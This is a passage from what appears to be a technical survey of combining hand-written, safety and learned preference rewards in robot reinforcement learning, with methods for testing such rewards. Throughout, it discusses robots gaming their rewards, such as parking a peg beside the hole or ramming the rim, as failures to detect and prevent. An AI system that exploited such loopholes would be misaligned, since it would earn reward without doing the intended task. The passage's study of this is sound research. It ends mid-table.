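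Read literally, the definition of C takes the minimum over all pairs of different policies, so any two equally safe policies make C zero and the penalty infinite. The formula gives sensible values only if C leaves out such pairs. The theorem's claim that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe for every task reward also can't hold in general, because a robot whose goal is closer than the unsafe state will go to the goal without any penalty. The formula is better understood as giving a penalty that is always sufficient but often larger than necessary.

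It also assumes no discounting and an episode that ends as soon as the robot enters an unsafe state. The force penalty on each peg attempt doesn't meet the second assumption, because the episode continues after a scrape. Ending the episode when the robot rams the rim would bring the task closer to the theory, but it could also reward ramming. Parking for 100 steps loses 2,000 points, so if the penalty is much below 2,000, a robot that can't yet insert the peg scores better by ramming the rim at the first opportunity. With rewards between −40 and 0, a limit of 100 steps and C = 1, the formula gives a penalty of 4,000, which is what the robot would lose by waiting at the mouth for the whole episode.

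D and C depend on every possible policy, so nobody can measure them on a real task. The practical algorithm in *ROSARL* tracks the highest and lowest returns the critic has predicted so far and uses the difference as the penalty, which amounts to setting C to 1. *ROSARL* also tested fixed penalties between 0 and 5 in a small grid world with lava, where each move had a 25% chance of being replaced by a random one. With small penalties, the robot learned to end up in the lava, and large penalties slowed learning. The automatic penalty gave a good balance between safety and learning speed.

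One test of the automatic penalty used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, where any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Ordinary training produced fast, risky routes and frequent collisions, as did two methods that place a separate limit on collisions. The automatic penalty greatly reduced the failure rate over 10 runs, but the robot earned less task reward because it took longer routes.

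### Setting a limit instead of a price

A safety constraint is a limit on unsafe events that the training method enforces separately from the reward. The engineer states an acceptable rate, such as one ram per 100 attempts, and doesn't have to guess how many points to deduct for a ram.

Lagrangian methods turn the limit back into a penalty and let the training program find its size. They maximise

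task return − μ × (rate of unsafe events − limit),

where μ, the multiplier, acts as the price of an unsafe event. After each round, the program raises μ if the robot exceeded the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the robot stayed within it.

In the peg example, suppose each update changes μ by 10,000 times the difference between the measured rate and the limit of 1%. A robot using the quick way rams the rim in 10% of attempts, so μ rises by 900 per update and passes 4,000 after five. If the robot then switches to the careful way, μ falls by 100 per update until it drops below 4,000 and the quick way again earns the higher reward. The robot uses the quick way in roughly one round out of ten, averaging one ram per 100 attempts. The program finds the 4,000-point penalty without the engineer having to calculate it, but the robot keeps switching between the two ways.

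If the limit is zero, the measured rate can never fall below it, so μ can rise but never come down. Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026) explain in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* that this growth of the multiplier can make Lagrangian training unstable near a zero limit. The same growth may partly explain why the Lagrangian method did poorly in the navigation test by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, who set the limit to zero, although they report that zero was the best setting they found.

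An epigraph method avoids the multiplier. It introduces a number z, a ceiling on the cost of doing the task, where cost is the negative of the task return. The method looks for the lowest ceiling that some safe policy can meet:

minimise z, subject to max(safety value, task cost − z) ≤ 0.

Training minimizes the larger of two values, the safety value and the task cost minus its ceiling. The safety value is positive if the method expects a violation and negative if it doesn't. If the safety value is 0.5 and the task cost is 100 below the ceiling, the maximum is 0.5, so training works only on removing the violation. If the safety value is −0.3 and the cost is 20 above the ceiling, the maximum is 20, so training works on the task. Taking the maximum prevents task reward from offsetting a violation, which enough reward can always do in a weighted sum.

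A constraint doesn't remove shortcuts, whichever method enforces it. A robot that parks the peg instead of inserting it still satisfies every limit on ramming, so the task reward has to make insertion worth more than parking.

### Penalties and constraints on the same zones

Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulated surgical instrument that an operator and a robot push together. The instrument has to follow a straight path, go around an obstacle and return to the path. The space around the obstacle has four zones: open space at least 15 mm from the obstacle's surface, a band from 7.5 to 15 mm where the instrument should skirt the surface, a part of that band reserved for rejoining the path, and a danger zone within 7.5 mm.

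Two of the three methods, MADDPG and rMAPPO, included safety penalties in the reward. MADDPG is an off-policy algorithm for several cooperating agents, and rMAPPO is a version of PPO for the same purpose. The reward subtracted points for being in the danger zone and for moving towards the obstacle, and subtracted more for a collision. The epigraph method kept most of the task terms but moved the danger and collision penalties into a separate safety signal, which turned positive when the clearance fell below 0.5 mm. Its safety value depends on the worst future value of this signal, so a brief violation isn't averaged out over a long, otherwise safe episode.

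In the simulations, a computer-controlled partner stood in for the operator. The table shows two of the harder tests. In the first, policies trained on a sphere had to avoid a cube, which was absent from their training. In the second, the obstacle was a perforated conical shell with two walls across the planned path.

| Test and method | Progress along the path | Steps in the danger zone | Steps in collision |
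|---|---|---|---|
| New cube, MADDPG with penalties | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| New cube, rMAPPO with penalties | 96% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| New cube, epigraph | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Shell, MADDPG with penalties | 58% | 0.56% | 0% |
| Shell, rMAPPO with penalties | 99.6% | 4.34% | 1.75% |
| Shell, epigraph | 99.5% | 0.25% | 0% |

The MADDPG rows show why a collision rate means little without a measure of progress. Like the parked peg, these policies avoided collisions mostly by not doing the task. On the cube, they stayed in front of the obstacle for much of the episode, and on the shell, two of the three runs stopped about 250 mm from the goal.

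The epigraph policies took wide detours to stay safe. On the cube, they were within 10 mm of the planned path on only 3% of steps, compared with 30% for rMAPPO. On the shell, the figures were 36% and 80%. No run on the shell counted as a success for any method, because even the best runs stopped just outside the required 10 mm of the goal.

Two people then took the partner's place through a hand-held device, with the sphere as the obstacle, for 10 trials of each robot policy. The policies trained with a fixed, spring-like partner completed every trial, but the two penalty methods were in collision on about 2% of steps, although they had had no collisions with that partner in simulation. The epigraph policy had no collisions and finished in 543 steps on average, against 551 and 625 for the penalty methods, so avoiding collisions didn't make it slower here. When the policies had trained with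 a partner that learned alongside them, the two penalty methods completed nine and seven of the 10 trials, while the epigraph policy completed all 10 without a collision.

This is good evidence that the epigraph method maintained distance more consistently, but it doesn't show that constraints beat penalties in general. The study used one set of penalty weights, and a larger collision penalty might have removed much of the difference. The methods also differed in their networks and critics. The spread in the operators' collision figures was more than twice the average, which suggests that a few bad trials produced most of the contact. The two operators had also supplied the data for tuning the device.

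The obstacle task also has the advantage that the instrument never needs to touch anything. In peg insertion, a minimum clearance would prevent the peg from entering the hole, so the safety signal would have to measure something like contact force minus the maximum acceptable force.

### Adding a learned human reward

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, combined all three parts of a hybrid reward for a simulated off-road robot. At each step, the robot receives

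r = r_env + λ × r_human.

The environment reward, r_env, contains a geometric scaffold and safety penalties. It adds points for progress and for reaching the goal, and subtracts points for passing close to obstacles, for jerky control and, most heavily, for collisions and leaving the area. The learned term, r_human, comes from 350 human comparisons of paths through the same scene. The program normalises r_env and r_human, so λ sets the weight of r_human.

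The residual designs in the previous section fit the correction with the hand-built reward already in the sum. Nayak and colleagues fit r_human on its own, then add it to the hand-built reward. Both terms can therefore reward the same thing, such as clearance, and the fitting does not adjust for the overlap.

The human reward was trained in four ways. The plain version used only the preference labels. A second was also trained to predict the reasons people ticked for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A third used regularization, which discourages large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next, and a fourth used both reasons and regularization. The ± figures are standard deviations, and the last column gives the share of blind comparisons in which three annotators chose the policy's path.

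| λ and training of the human reward | Clearance | Path length | Success | Chosen by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, labels only | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 11.44 ± 1.46 | 66.7 ± 4.7% | 33% |
| 0.1, with reasons | 1.90 ± 0.27 | 11.25 ± 0.52 | 73.3 ± 0.0% | 65% |
| 0.1, with regularization | 1.80 ± 0.23 | 11.16 ± 0.36 | 75.0 ± 2.4% | 68% |
| 0.1, with both | 1.99 ± 0.30 | 11.29 ± 0.87 | 78.3 ± 2.4% | 67% |
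| 0.2, labels only | 1.78 ± 0.14 | 11.72 ± 1.33 | 65.0 ± 2.4% | 23% |
| 0.2, with reasons | 2.01 ± 0.14 | 11.65 ± 0.52 | 68.3 ± 2.4% | 67% |
| 0.2, with regularization | 2.05 ± 0.05 | 12.04 ± 1.11 | 81.7 ± 7.1% | 82% |
| 0.2, with both | 2.18 ± 0.07 | 11.20 ± 1.33 | 73.3 ± 4.7% | 80% |

The robot succeeded in 67.5 ± 4.2% of runs with the environment reward alone. Adding a human reward trained only on labels didn't improve this (66.7% and 65.0%), and the annotators rejected most of the resulting paths. Regularization produced the highest success rate and approval with no extra human effort. This fits the earlier point that comparisons leave the size of a learned reward poorly determined, so a reward that ranks clips well can still be too uneven to add to another one.

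Many of the smaller differences are within the spread of the results. The path lengths overlap throughout, and the clearances overlap at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.2, adding both reasons and regularization raised clearance from 1.78 to 2.18, well beyond the spread. Doubling λ had no consistent effect on success, which rose with regularization alone and fell with the other three versions.

In a separate comparison at λ = 0.2, the combined reward reached 77.5 ± 5.7% success and the environment reward alone reached 67.5 ± 4.2%, so the ranges barely avoid overlapping. The average path lengths were nearly the same, at 10.92 for the combined reward and 11.02 for the environment reward. The combined reward's figures don't match any of the four versions at λ = 0.2 in the table, and Nayak and colleagues don't say how they trained the human reward for this comparison.

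The pairs of example paths that illustrate the gain in clearance come only from runs in which the robot reached the goal. This selection is reasonable for judging style but misleading for judging safety, because it leaves out every run that ended in a collision. The success rate doesn't isolate safety either, since a robot that runs out of time also fails. Every version kept the hand-written collision penalty, so the study doesn't test whether the learned term could replace it.

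### Learning safety from labels

An operator could teach safety through preferences alone, without a written penalty. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, using a simulated racing car for which driving on the grass counted as unsafe. The person first says whether each of two clips is safe. If only one is safe, it automatically becomes the preferred clip. If both are safe, the person says which is better.

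The reward model's target probability for the preferred clip is 1 when the choice was based on safety, but only 0.75 when both clips were safe. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model matches 0.75 when the preferred clip leads by ln 3, or about 1.1 points, and any larger lead increases the loss. With a target of 1, a larger lead always reduces the loss, so the lead of a safe clip over an unsafe one keeps growing during training. The target in effect sets the size of the safety penalty, and lowering it from 1 to just 0.98 would stop the lead at about 3.9 points.

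With 500 labelled pairs, the safety questions significantly reduced the time the car spent on the grass compared with ordinary preferences (p = 0.004, or p = 0.02 when ordinary answers could include ties). The car slowed down before bends and its score fell, and the drop was significant compared with the version that allowed ties. The safety questions added less than a second per pair.

The method also helps with the shortage of unsafe clips. A person drove for about five minutes in a neural network simulator trained on recorded drives, deliberately going off the road at times. The car could then use the learned reward to plan its actions without any real trial and error, whereas a conventional learner was on the grass for about 50,000 training steps. The recordings had to include some unsafe driving for the simulator to reproduce it.

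Wrong answers do much more damage when they concern safety. Corrupting 60% of the answers comparing pairs of safe clips had little effect on the car. When the pairs included an unsafe clip, the method was somewhat robust to error rates up to 10% but failed above 15%. People may be reliable enough to keep errors that low. A second labeller disagreed with the first on about 2% of the pairs involving safety and 23% of the others, excluding pairs that either skipped.

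With these questions, any two unsafe clips count as equal, however unsafe each one is. A car with one wheel on the kerb therefore ties with one deep in the grass. Likewise, lightly scraping the peg would tie with ramming it hard enough to cause damage if the operator called both unsafe.

In a harder version with potholes and other cars, Kazantzidis and colleagues gave each hazard its own target. Lowering the targets for potholes and cars from 1 to 0.98 nearly eliminated driving on the grass but increased contact with potholes and other cars. Lowering only the target for cars also led to more contact with potholes, because collisions pushed the car into them. Penalties for different hazards can therefore interact even when the reward lists them separately.

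### Safety shared across a crowd

People who want different things from a robot may still agree on what is dangerous. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty of K for every unsafe step. They prove that everyone prefers every safe episode to every unsafe one if

K > 2 × L × (largest personal reward for one step, ignoring sign),

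where L is the number of steps. Two episodes can differ by at most that amount in personal reward, so a single unsafe step outweighs it. With enough labels, a single reward model then also ranks every safe episode above every unsafe one.

If the distance reward represented an operator's personal goals, with a maximum size of 40 and 100 steps per episode, K would have to exceed 8,000. These rewards run only from −40 to 0, however, so 4,000 would be enough. An operator with such a penalty would rather watch the robot hold the peg at the mouth for a whole episode than see one ram. That is believable if the unsafe event is hitting a person, but less so if it is a scrape, which many operators would accept for a faster insertion.

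This learned reward contains the crowd's goals as well as its safety judgements, which causes problems when an engineer adds it to the reward for a new task. Lin and Brown tested this in six simulated environments, using a program to produce the labels from known rewards. The table averages the results. A reward of 1 matches a method with access to the true safety signal, and a safety cost of 1 matches training on the task reward alone.

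| Training signal | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward and true safety signal | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward plus reward from crowd labels, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Task reward plus reward from labels about safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Behaviours learned from crowd labels, two versions | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |

The weighted sum was sensitive to its weights. When one group supplied ten times as many labels as the others and the task reward had 90% of the weight, the robot did well on the tasks but was often unsafe. When the learned reward had 90% of the weight, the robot was safe but did well only on tasks that matched that group's goals.

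Lin and Brown's own method, in the last row, learns a set of behaviours that different users would approve of, then trains a second policy to choose among them using only the new task's reward. This avoids adding rewards together, and every behaviour the policy can choose already reflects the users' shared concern for safety. Giving one group ten times as many labels changed the method's average reward and cost by less than 0.02, while the weighted sum, averaged over different weights, got worse by at least 0.1. However, randomly reversing labels made Lin and Brown's method less safe.

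The row with labels about safety only is the more useful result for a hybrid reward. Adding a learned term worked about as well as having the true signal, as long as the labels concerned only safety. This supports Kazantzidis and colleagues' use of separate safety questions. An engineer who wants a learned safety term should probably ask operators about safety directly rather than try to infer it from their general preferences.

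### Writing safety by hand or learning it

Hand-written safety penalties are most justified where a sensor or simulator can measure a danger that the operator might not see. A written rule also applies to events that no clip has shown, and an engineer can inspect it before training starts. In Lin and Brown's experiments, methods that inferred safety from mixed labels came close to the method with the true signal but had slightly higher safety costs. Learning is least useful for hazards that are easy to write down, such as the forbidden areas and speed limits in those experiments.

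Learning is more useful where the danger is hard to define. A person can recognise that a blade is uncomfortably close to someone without being able to say how many centimetres would be enough. A written rule can also measure the wrong thing, such as the kitchen robot's distance to the centre of the stove. In the racing experiments, people marked down clips in which the car headed towards an obstacle, even if it hadn't hit anything yet. A penalty for collisions alone would not have applied until the car hit something.

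For the peg, it seems sensible to write the force limit by hand and use operators' labels to choose between insertions that stay within it. The learned term then needs a bound, or it could make exceeding the limit worthwhile. If the learned correction can add or subtract at most 1 point per step, its totals for two 100-step episodes can differ by at most 200 points. The distance term, scaled so that 20 mm is one point, can add about 200 more. A penalty above 400 points per ram therefore outweighs both together. An untrained robot would incur that penalty often, so the engineer might have to raise it gradually as the robot improves, or enforce the limit as a constraint. None of these studies tried dividing the reward this way on a task that requires contact.

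## Testing a combined reward

When a robot switches from waiting at the mouth of the hole to resting the peg on the table, its return rises from −4,000 to −2,000. This looks like improvement on a chart of training progress, but the robot's success rate stays at zero.

Returns can't be used to compare reward designs either. A parked robot gets −2,000 under the original distance reward and −4,100 under the repaired one, though it does the same thing in both cases. A fair test needs measurements that don't depend on any of the competing rewards.

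### What to measure

The main measurement is a success criterion that the designer fixes in advance and keeps out of the reward. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used one for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Participants tuned the weights of eight reward terms, and the researchers scored the trained policies by how often at least one leg came down on the landing pad. Because this rate doesn't depend on the weights for its definition, it can be used to compare policies trained with different weights.

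The criterion becomes less useful if the engineer keeps adjusting the reward until the success rate goes up, because the engineer is then fitting the reward to the test. The final test should therefore use starting positions that were not used in tuning.

A success rate can also miss how the robot succeeded, as when the simulated arm in *CoRe* drove in the nail with the handle of the hammer. The test should therefore also record:

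- how often the robot uses each known shortcut;
- how often it commits a safety violation, and how severe each one is;
- the smallest clearance in each episode from anything it shouldn't touch;
- how many labels the operators gave, and how long they took.

The violation rate depends on whether one divides by episodes or by attempts. Suppose a robot parks in 90 episodes out of 100, tries to insert the peg in the other ten and rams the rim once. It rams the rim in 1% of episodes but in 10% of attempts, and the second figure predicts how often it will do so once it no longer parks. The peak force in each attempt shows severity, separating a light scrape from a damaging blow. Average clearance is a poor measure because one near miss hardly changes it.

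### Isolating each part

To see most of what each part of the reward contributes, it is enough to compare four versions: geometric terms only, preferences only, geometric terms with safety penalties, and all three together.

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Geometric only, against geometric with penalties | Whether the penalties reduce violations, and whether they discourage the robot from trying |
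| Geometric with penalties, against all three | What the labels add |
| Preferences only, against all three | What the hand-written terms add for the same number of labels |

A fifth version, with geometric terms and preferences but no penalties, would show whether the preference labels already deter violations. In the peg task, they probably wouldn't deter excessive force, because operators can't see it.

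The two versions that use preferences should get the same number of labels. The other two use none, so to keep the test fair, the engineer should get extra tuning time equal to the time the operators spend labeling. At four seconds a label, 500 labels take about 33 minutes, which is enough to try a few more penalty weights.

Tuning effort needs the same care, because Booth and colleagues found that changing the discount factor or learning rate can almost completely reorder a ranking of rewards. Each version of the reward should get its own search over the training settings, with the same number of trials. Tuning the settings for the combined reward and reusing them for the others gives the combined reward an advantage.

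The timing of the comparison also matters. In one summary of their robot-arm results, Cao and colleagues compared success rates as soon as any one method had reached 100% in eight of its ten runs. This measures speed reasonably well, but it makes a slower method that catches up later look worse than it is. Reporting the final success rates as well would solve this problem.

### Scripted teachers and people

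Most of the preference experiments described so far used a scripted teacher, a program that labels clips using a true reward hidden from the robot. It can provide thousands of labels for free, and it lets researchers score the result exactly. Its weakness is that, unlike a person, it usually makes no mistakes.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built around six scripted teachers, five of which each depart from perfect answers in one way.

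| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total true reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it makes more errors on close pairs |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips score below a threshold |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their scores are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

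The myopic teacher represents a person who mainly remembers the end of a clip. In a 50-step clip, the first step has about 0.6% of the weight of the last. If the robot rammed the rim early and then seated the peg, this teacher would barely count the ramming.

Lee and colleagues tested *PEBBLE* and a PPO-based version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods often did badly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. On the four-legged robot, the skip and equal teachers led to better results than the oracle, so an operator who admits uncertainty may be more useful than one who always chooses.

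These settings don't automatically transfer to a new task, because the stochastic teacher's error rate depends on the units of the true reward. For example, the teacher might use the peg's distance reward to compare a 50-step clip of parking with one of waiting at the mouth. The clips' total rewards differ by 1,000 if distance is in millimetres, so the teacher would practically never err, but they differ by only 1 if it is in metres, and the teacher would then err 27% of the time.

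The equal teacher has a similar problem. *RIME* (2024), a later method for learning from noisy preferences, sets the threshold for a tie at

threshold = (clip length / episode length) × average return × 0.1.

If a clip lasts a tenth of an episode and the average return is 600, two clips tie when their returns differ by less than 6 points. But returns on the peg task are all negative or zero, so the threshold is never positive and the teacher would never report a tie. An engineer who copies the teachers should check how often they actually make errors, skip comparisons and report ties.

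The loss function can limit the damage from wrong labels. Muslimani and colleagues propose Soft-TAC, which gives each pair a loss of

1 − y × tanh(α × (R_A − R_B)),

where y is 1 if the person chose clip A and −1 if they chose B, and α sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference in reward. One wrong label can add at most 2, whereas the ordinary cross-entropy loss has no upper limit. They prove that, as α grows without bound, random errors on fewer than half the labels leave the best reward unchanged. At that extreme the curve becomes a step with no slope for training to follow, so the guarantee describes an ideal case. On three simulated tasks, Soft-TAC matched or beat cross-entropy.

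None of these teachers makes the most worrying human error, a mistake that every operator makes on the same clips, such as taking a peg behind the post for one inside it. One could simulate this error by limiting a teacher to what the operator's display shows, for example by removing contact force from its hidden reward. Comparing the results against the full hidden reward would then show how much damage the missing information does.

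Scripted teachers are useful for testing whether a method works in principle and how quickly it fails as errors increase. Showing that a robot behaves as operators want requires labels from operators, but then there is no hidden reward for scoring the result. The closest substitute is a blind comparison, in which people who gave none of the training labels choose between the trained robots without knowing which is which.

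### Checks on the reward before training

Some faults in a reward can be found before training a policy. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight sanity checks and applies them to published rewards for self-driving cars. A reward that fails any of the first four has a problem, while failing any of the others is a warning. The right-hand column applies the checks to the peg's distance reward.

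| Check | Result for the peg |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping, meaning guidance on how to behave with no guarantee that it preserves the best policy? | Yes, it pays for being close |
| Does it rank any pair of behaviours against clear human agreement? | Yes, parking beats waiting at the mouth |
| Does it accept the wrong amount of risk? | Yes, it favours parking unless attempts succeed 56% of the time |
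| Does a trained policy exploit a loophole? | Yes, if it parks |
| Does the reward leave out something that matters? | Yes, force and contact with the post |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No, it has only one term |
| Did the designer tune it by trial and error on a learning robot? | No |
| Is the description incomplete? | Yes, it doesn't give the duration of a step |

The third check uses an indifference point. The designer takes a safe default, a risky success and a risky failure, and finds the success probability p at which the gamble has the same return as the default:

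default return = p × success return + (1 − p) × failure return.

For the peg, p is the 56% calculated earlier. The designer then asks the operator what success rate would make an attempt worthwhile. If a failed attempt does no harm, the answer may well be 5% or lower.

Knox and colleagues could make these comparisons for nine driving rewards. Seven gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that never left its parking space. Even the strictest of the nine would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as they estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. The estimate is rough and one of the rewards came from a racing game, but a 2,000-fold difference leaves room for a large error.

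The same calculation shows that the driving rewards allow too much risk and the peg reward too little. The calculation takes minutes and seems worth doing for any reward that combines progress with penalties.

#### The trajectory alignment coefficient

The second check finds a single pair in the wrong order. The trajectory alignment coefficient extends it to a score for a whole set of pairs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it as

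(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

For example, the operator might rank four recordings of the peg from best to worst: a clean insertion, an equally fast insertion that rams the rim, waiting at the mouth, and parking. Of the six pairs these form, the distance reward orders four correctly, reverses waiting and parking, and ties the two insertions, so it scores 3/√30, or 0.55. The repaired reward puts parking last and scores 0.91. Adding a force penalty that separates the two insertions without changing the rest of the order raises the score to 1.

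Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners in the Hungry Thirsty grid world. Participants repeatedly chose which of two rewards would train better policies. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and a ranked set of 12 recordings. When they also saw the coefficient, they chose correctly 93% of the time and reported a lower workload. However, the ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's own score, so it had none of the errors a real expert might make.

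The Lunar Lander study was more realistic. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips by hand, and 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights. Rewards from the six who saw the coefficient led to landings on the pad in 63% of trials, versus 20% for the five who saw only the two returns for each pair. The standard errors were 18 and 20 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants who saw the coefficient also did almost as much tuning, adjusting the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

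*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient instead of trained policies, partly because training in its environments was resource-intensive and partly because the coefficient covers all the recordings, including those a trained policy would never produce. But because it covers them all, a reward can score well while ranking the wrong recording first. Suppose a reward orders 12 recordings perfectly except that it puts the worst one, a shortcut, first. It gets 55 of the 66 pairs right and scores 0.67. A reward for four recordings that only swaps two neighbours in the middle also scores 0.67. Training would lead the robot to the shortcut in the first case and to the right behaviour in the second, so an engineer should always check which recording ranks first.

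#### Distances between reward functions

If the true reward is known, as in a benchmark, researchers can measure how far another reward is from it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) argues that judging a reward by the policy it trains can make a good reward look bad if training fails, or a bad one look good if its faults don't show in the test environment. For example, if a person ranks three outcomes A, B, C and the reward ranks them A, C, B, the robot goes to A under either ranking, and the error shows only when A is blocked and the robot goes to C instead of B.

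Their measure, EPIC, works in two steps. The first removes potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the best policy. For a move from state s to s′ by action a, the adjusted reward is

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the average runs over randomly drawn actions A and states S and S′. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term and raises the average by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The second step finds the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Identical rewards are at distance 0, uncorrelated ones at 0.71 and opposite ones at 1.

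Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much true return the robot can lose, if the sample covers the moves it will make. To show why this condition matters, they designed a reward called Mirage for a simulated maze. It matched the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it was higher than at the goal.

| Reward | Distance, moves from a random policy | Distance, moves from a mixture of random and expert policies | True return after training |
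|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Mirage seemed closer to the true reward than the reward learned from preferences did when both were judged on random moves, because those moves rarely reached the spot where Mirage was wrong. Yet Mirage produced a far worse policy. For the peg, a sample would hide the parking fault in the same way if it included no moves beside the post and below its rim.

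EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it also evaluates rewards on impossible moves. This is harmless for a written formula, but a learned reward may give an arbitrary value to a peg that jumps from the table into the hole. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces DARD, a measure that draws next states from a model of how the environment behaves. For learned rewards in simulated navigation and arm tasks, DARD predicted policy performance significantly better than EPIC.

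*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between rewards that are small if and only if the worst-case loss is low. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random problems, one of these distances had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss from using the wrong reward, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. In a continuous arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the real distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the four rewards tested against the true one in the expected order, so they are more useful for comparing candidates than as absolute values.

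EPIC can also miss the effect of shaping when episodes have a fixed length. It assigns a distance of 0 between a task reward and the same reward with potential-based shaping, but in the 100-step peg episode, uncorrected shaping gave parking 20 points more than a failed attempt. The alignment coefficient would reflect this difference because it is computed from the returns of 100-step recordings.

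The larger limitation is that somebody has to know the true reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends these distances for cases where a dataset contains it. When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. This is risky when the methods share a source of error, such as a misleading camera. For an engineer with a real robot and a few operators, the sanity checks and the coefficient are more practical.

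### How many runs and how many trials

Training starts from random numbers determined by a seed, and two runs with different seeds can produce very different policies. A thousand test episodes with one trained policy provide a lot of information about that policy but little about how reliably the reward produces good ones. The researcher has to repeat the whole training process with different seeds to measure that reliability.

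Cao and colleagues and *B-Pref* both summarise ten runs by the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. This measure varies less than an ordinary mean when a few runs go unusually well or badly. If eight runs reach success rates of 0, 0, 90, 92, 94, 96, 98 and 100%, the mean is 71%. The interquartile mean drops the two lowest and two highest values and is 93%.

If the two failed runs parked the peg, the interquartile mean has excluded the behavior the test was meant to find. It is a sensible summary of typical performance, but the researcher should also report every run's result, or at least how many ended in a shortcut. Even if none of ten runs parked the peg, the true rate of parking could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

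The same calculation applies to safety violations. If a robot violates a limit in a fraction v of trials, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − v)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the v that makes this chance 5%:

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials with no violation | Highest true rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

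Showing that the violation rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a violation, or 473 trials in total if one violation occurs. These counts apply only if the trials are independent and run under the conditions the robot will face in use, so 299 repeats from one starting position would prove much less.

Comparisons between designs are weaker still. If two equally safe designs run 20 trials each and produce two violations in total, both violations will fall on the same design 49% of the time, so a result of 0 against 2 is no reason to choose either. Measuring peak force can often distinguish designs in fewer trials, because every trial gives a reading.

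### A test that would catch parking

The details below are illustrative. An insertion counts as successful if, at the last step, the peg's tip is within 1 mm of the height of the hole's bottom and within 1 mm of the hole's axis. Both conditions are necessary because a peg resting on the table beside the hole is already at the right height. In simulation, the test uses the true positions. On the real robot, a switch at the bottom of the hole could detect insertion, since a peg on the table can't press it.

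An episode counts as parked if the tip spends the last 20 steps below the height of the rim and more than 10 mm from the axis. A second category is waiting at the mouth, and a third is resting an empty gripper on the post. Somebody should watch every failure that fits none of these, since it may be a shortcut nobody has thought of.

Half the episodes should begin with the tip on the table beside the post. A robot that inserts well when it starts from above but never lifts the tip off the table is still caught in the learning trap. The test should also score a demonstrated insertion under the training reward, the check described earlier for distinguishing a learning trap from a wrong optimum.

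The next table uses the distance reward, the earlier invented figures and the assumption that the third robot also rams the rim in a tenth of its attempts.

| Robot | Training return | Seated | Parked | Rams per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick insertion | −400 | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Careful insertion | −800 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tries every time, succeeds in half | −2,200 | 50% | 0% | 10% |
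| Parks every time | −2,000 | 0% | 100% | No attempts |

Training return ranks the parked robot above the one that seats half its pegs, and the quick robot above the careful one. The other columns show both problems. To claim a parking rate below 1%, the engineer needs 299 episodes without parking. At 20 seconds each, these take about an hour and 40 minutes, plus the time to reset the peg. That is practical for a final test but not after every change to the reward.

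### How the combined designs were tested

None of the studies of the four combined designs described earlier ran the full comparison. The studies of the three correction methods compared each method with a reward learned from labels alone, but none varied safety penalties separately. The navigation study varied the learned term and kept the penalties in every version. None of these studies measured contact force, which is the main safety concern for the peg.

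| Design | Teacher | Hidden criterion | Safety measure | Training runs | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual reward (Cao and colleagues) | Scripted, with reversed labels in some tests; five volunteers on one task | Task success, or true return for walking | None separate | 10 in the main tests | Franka Panda arm |
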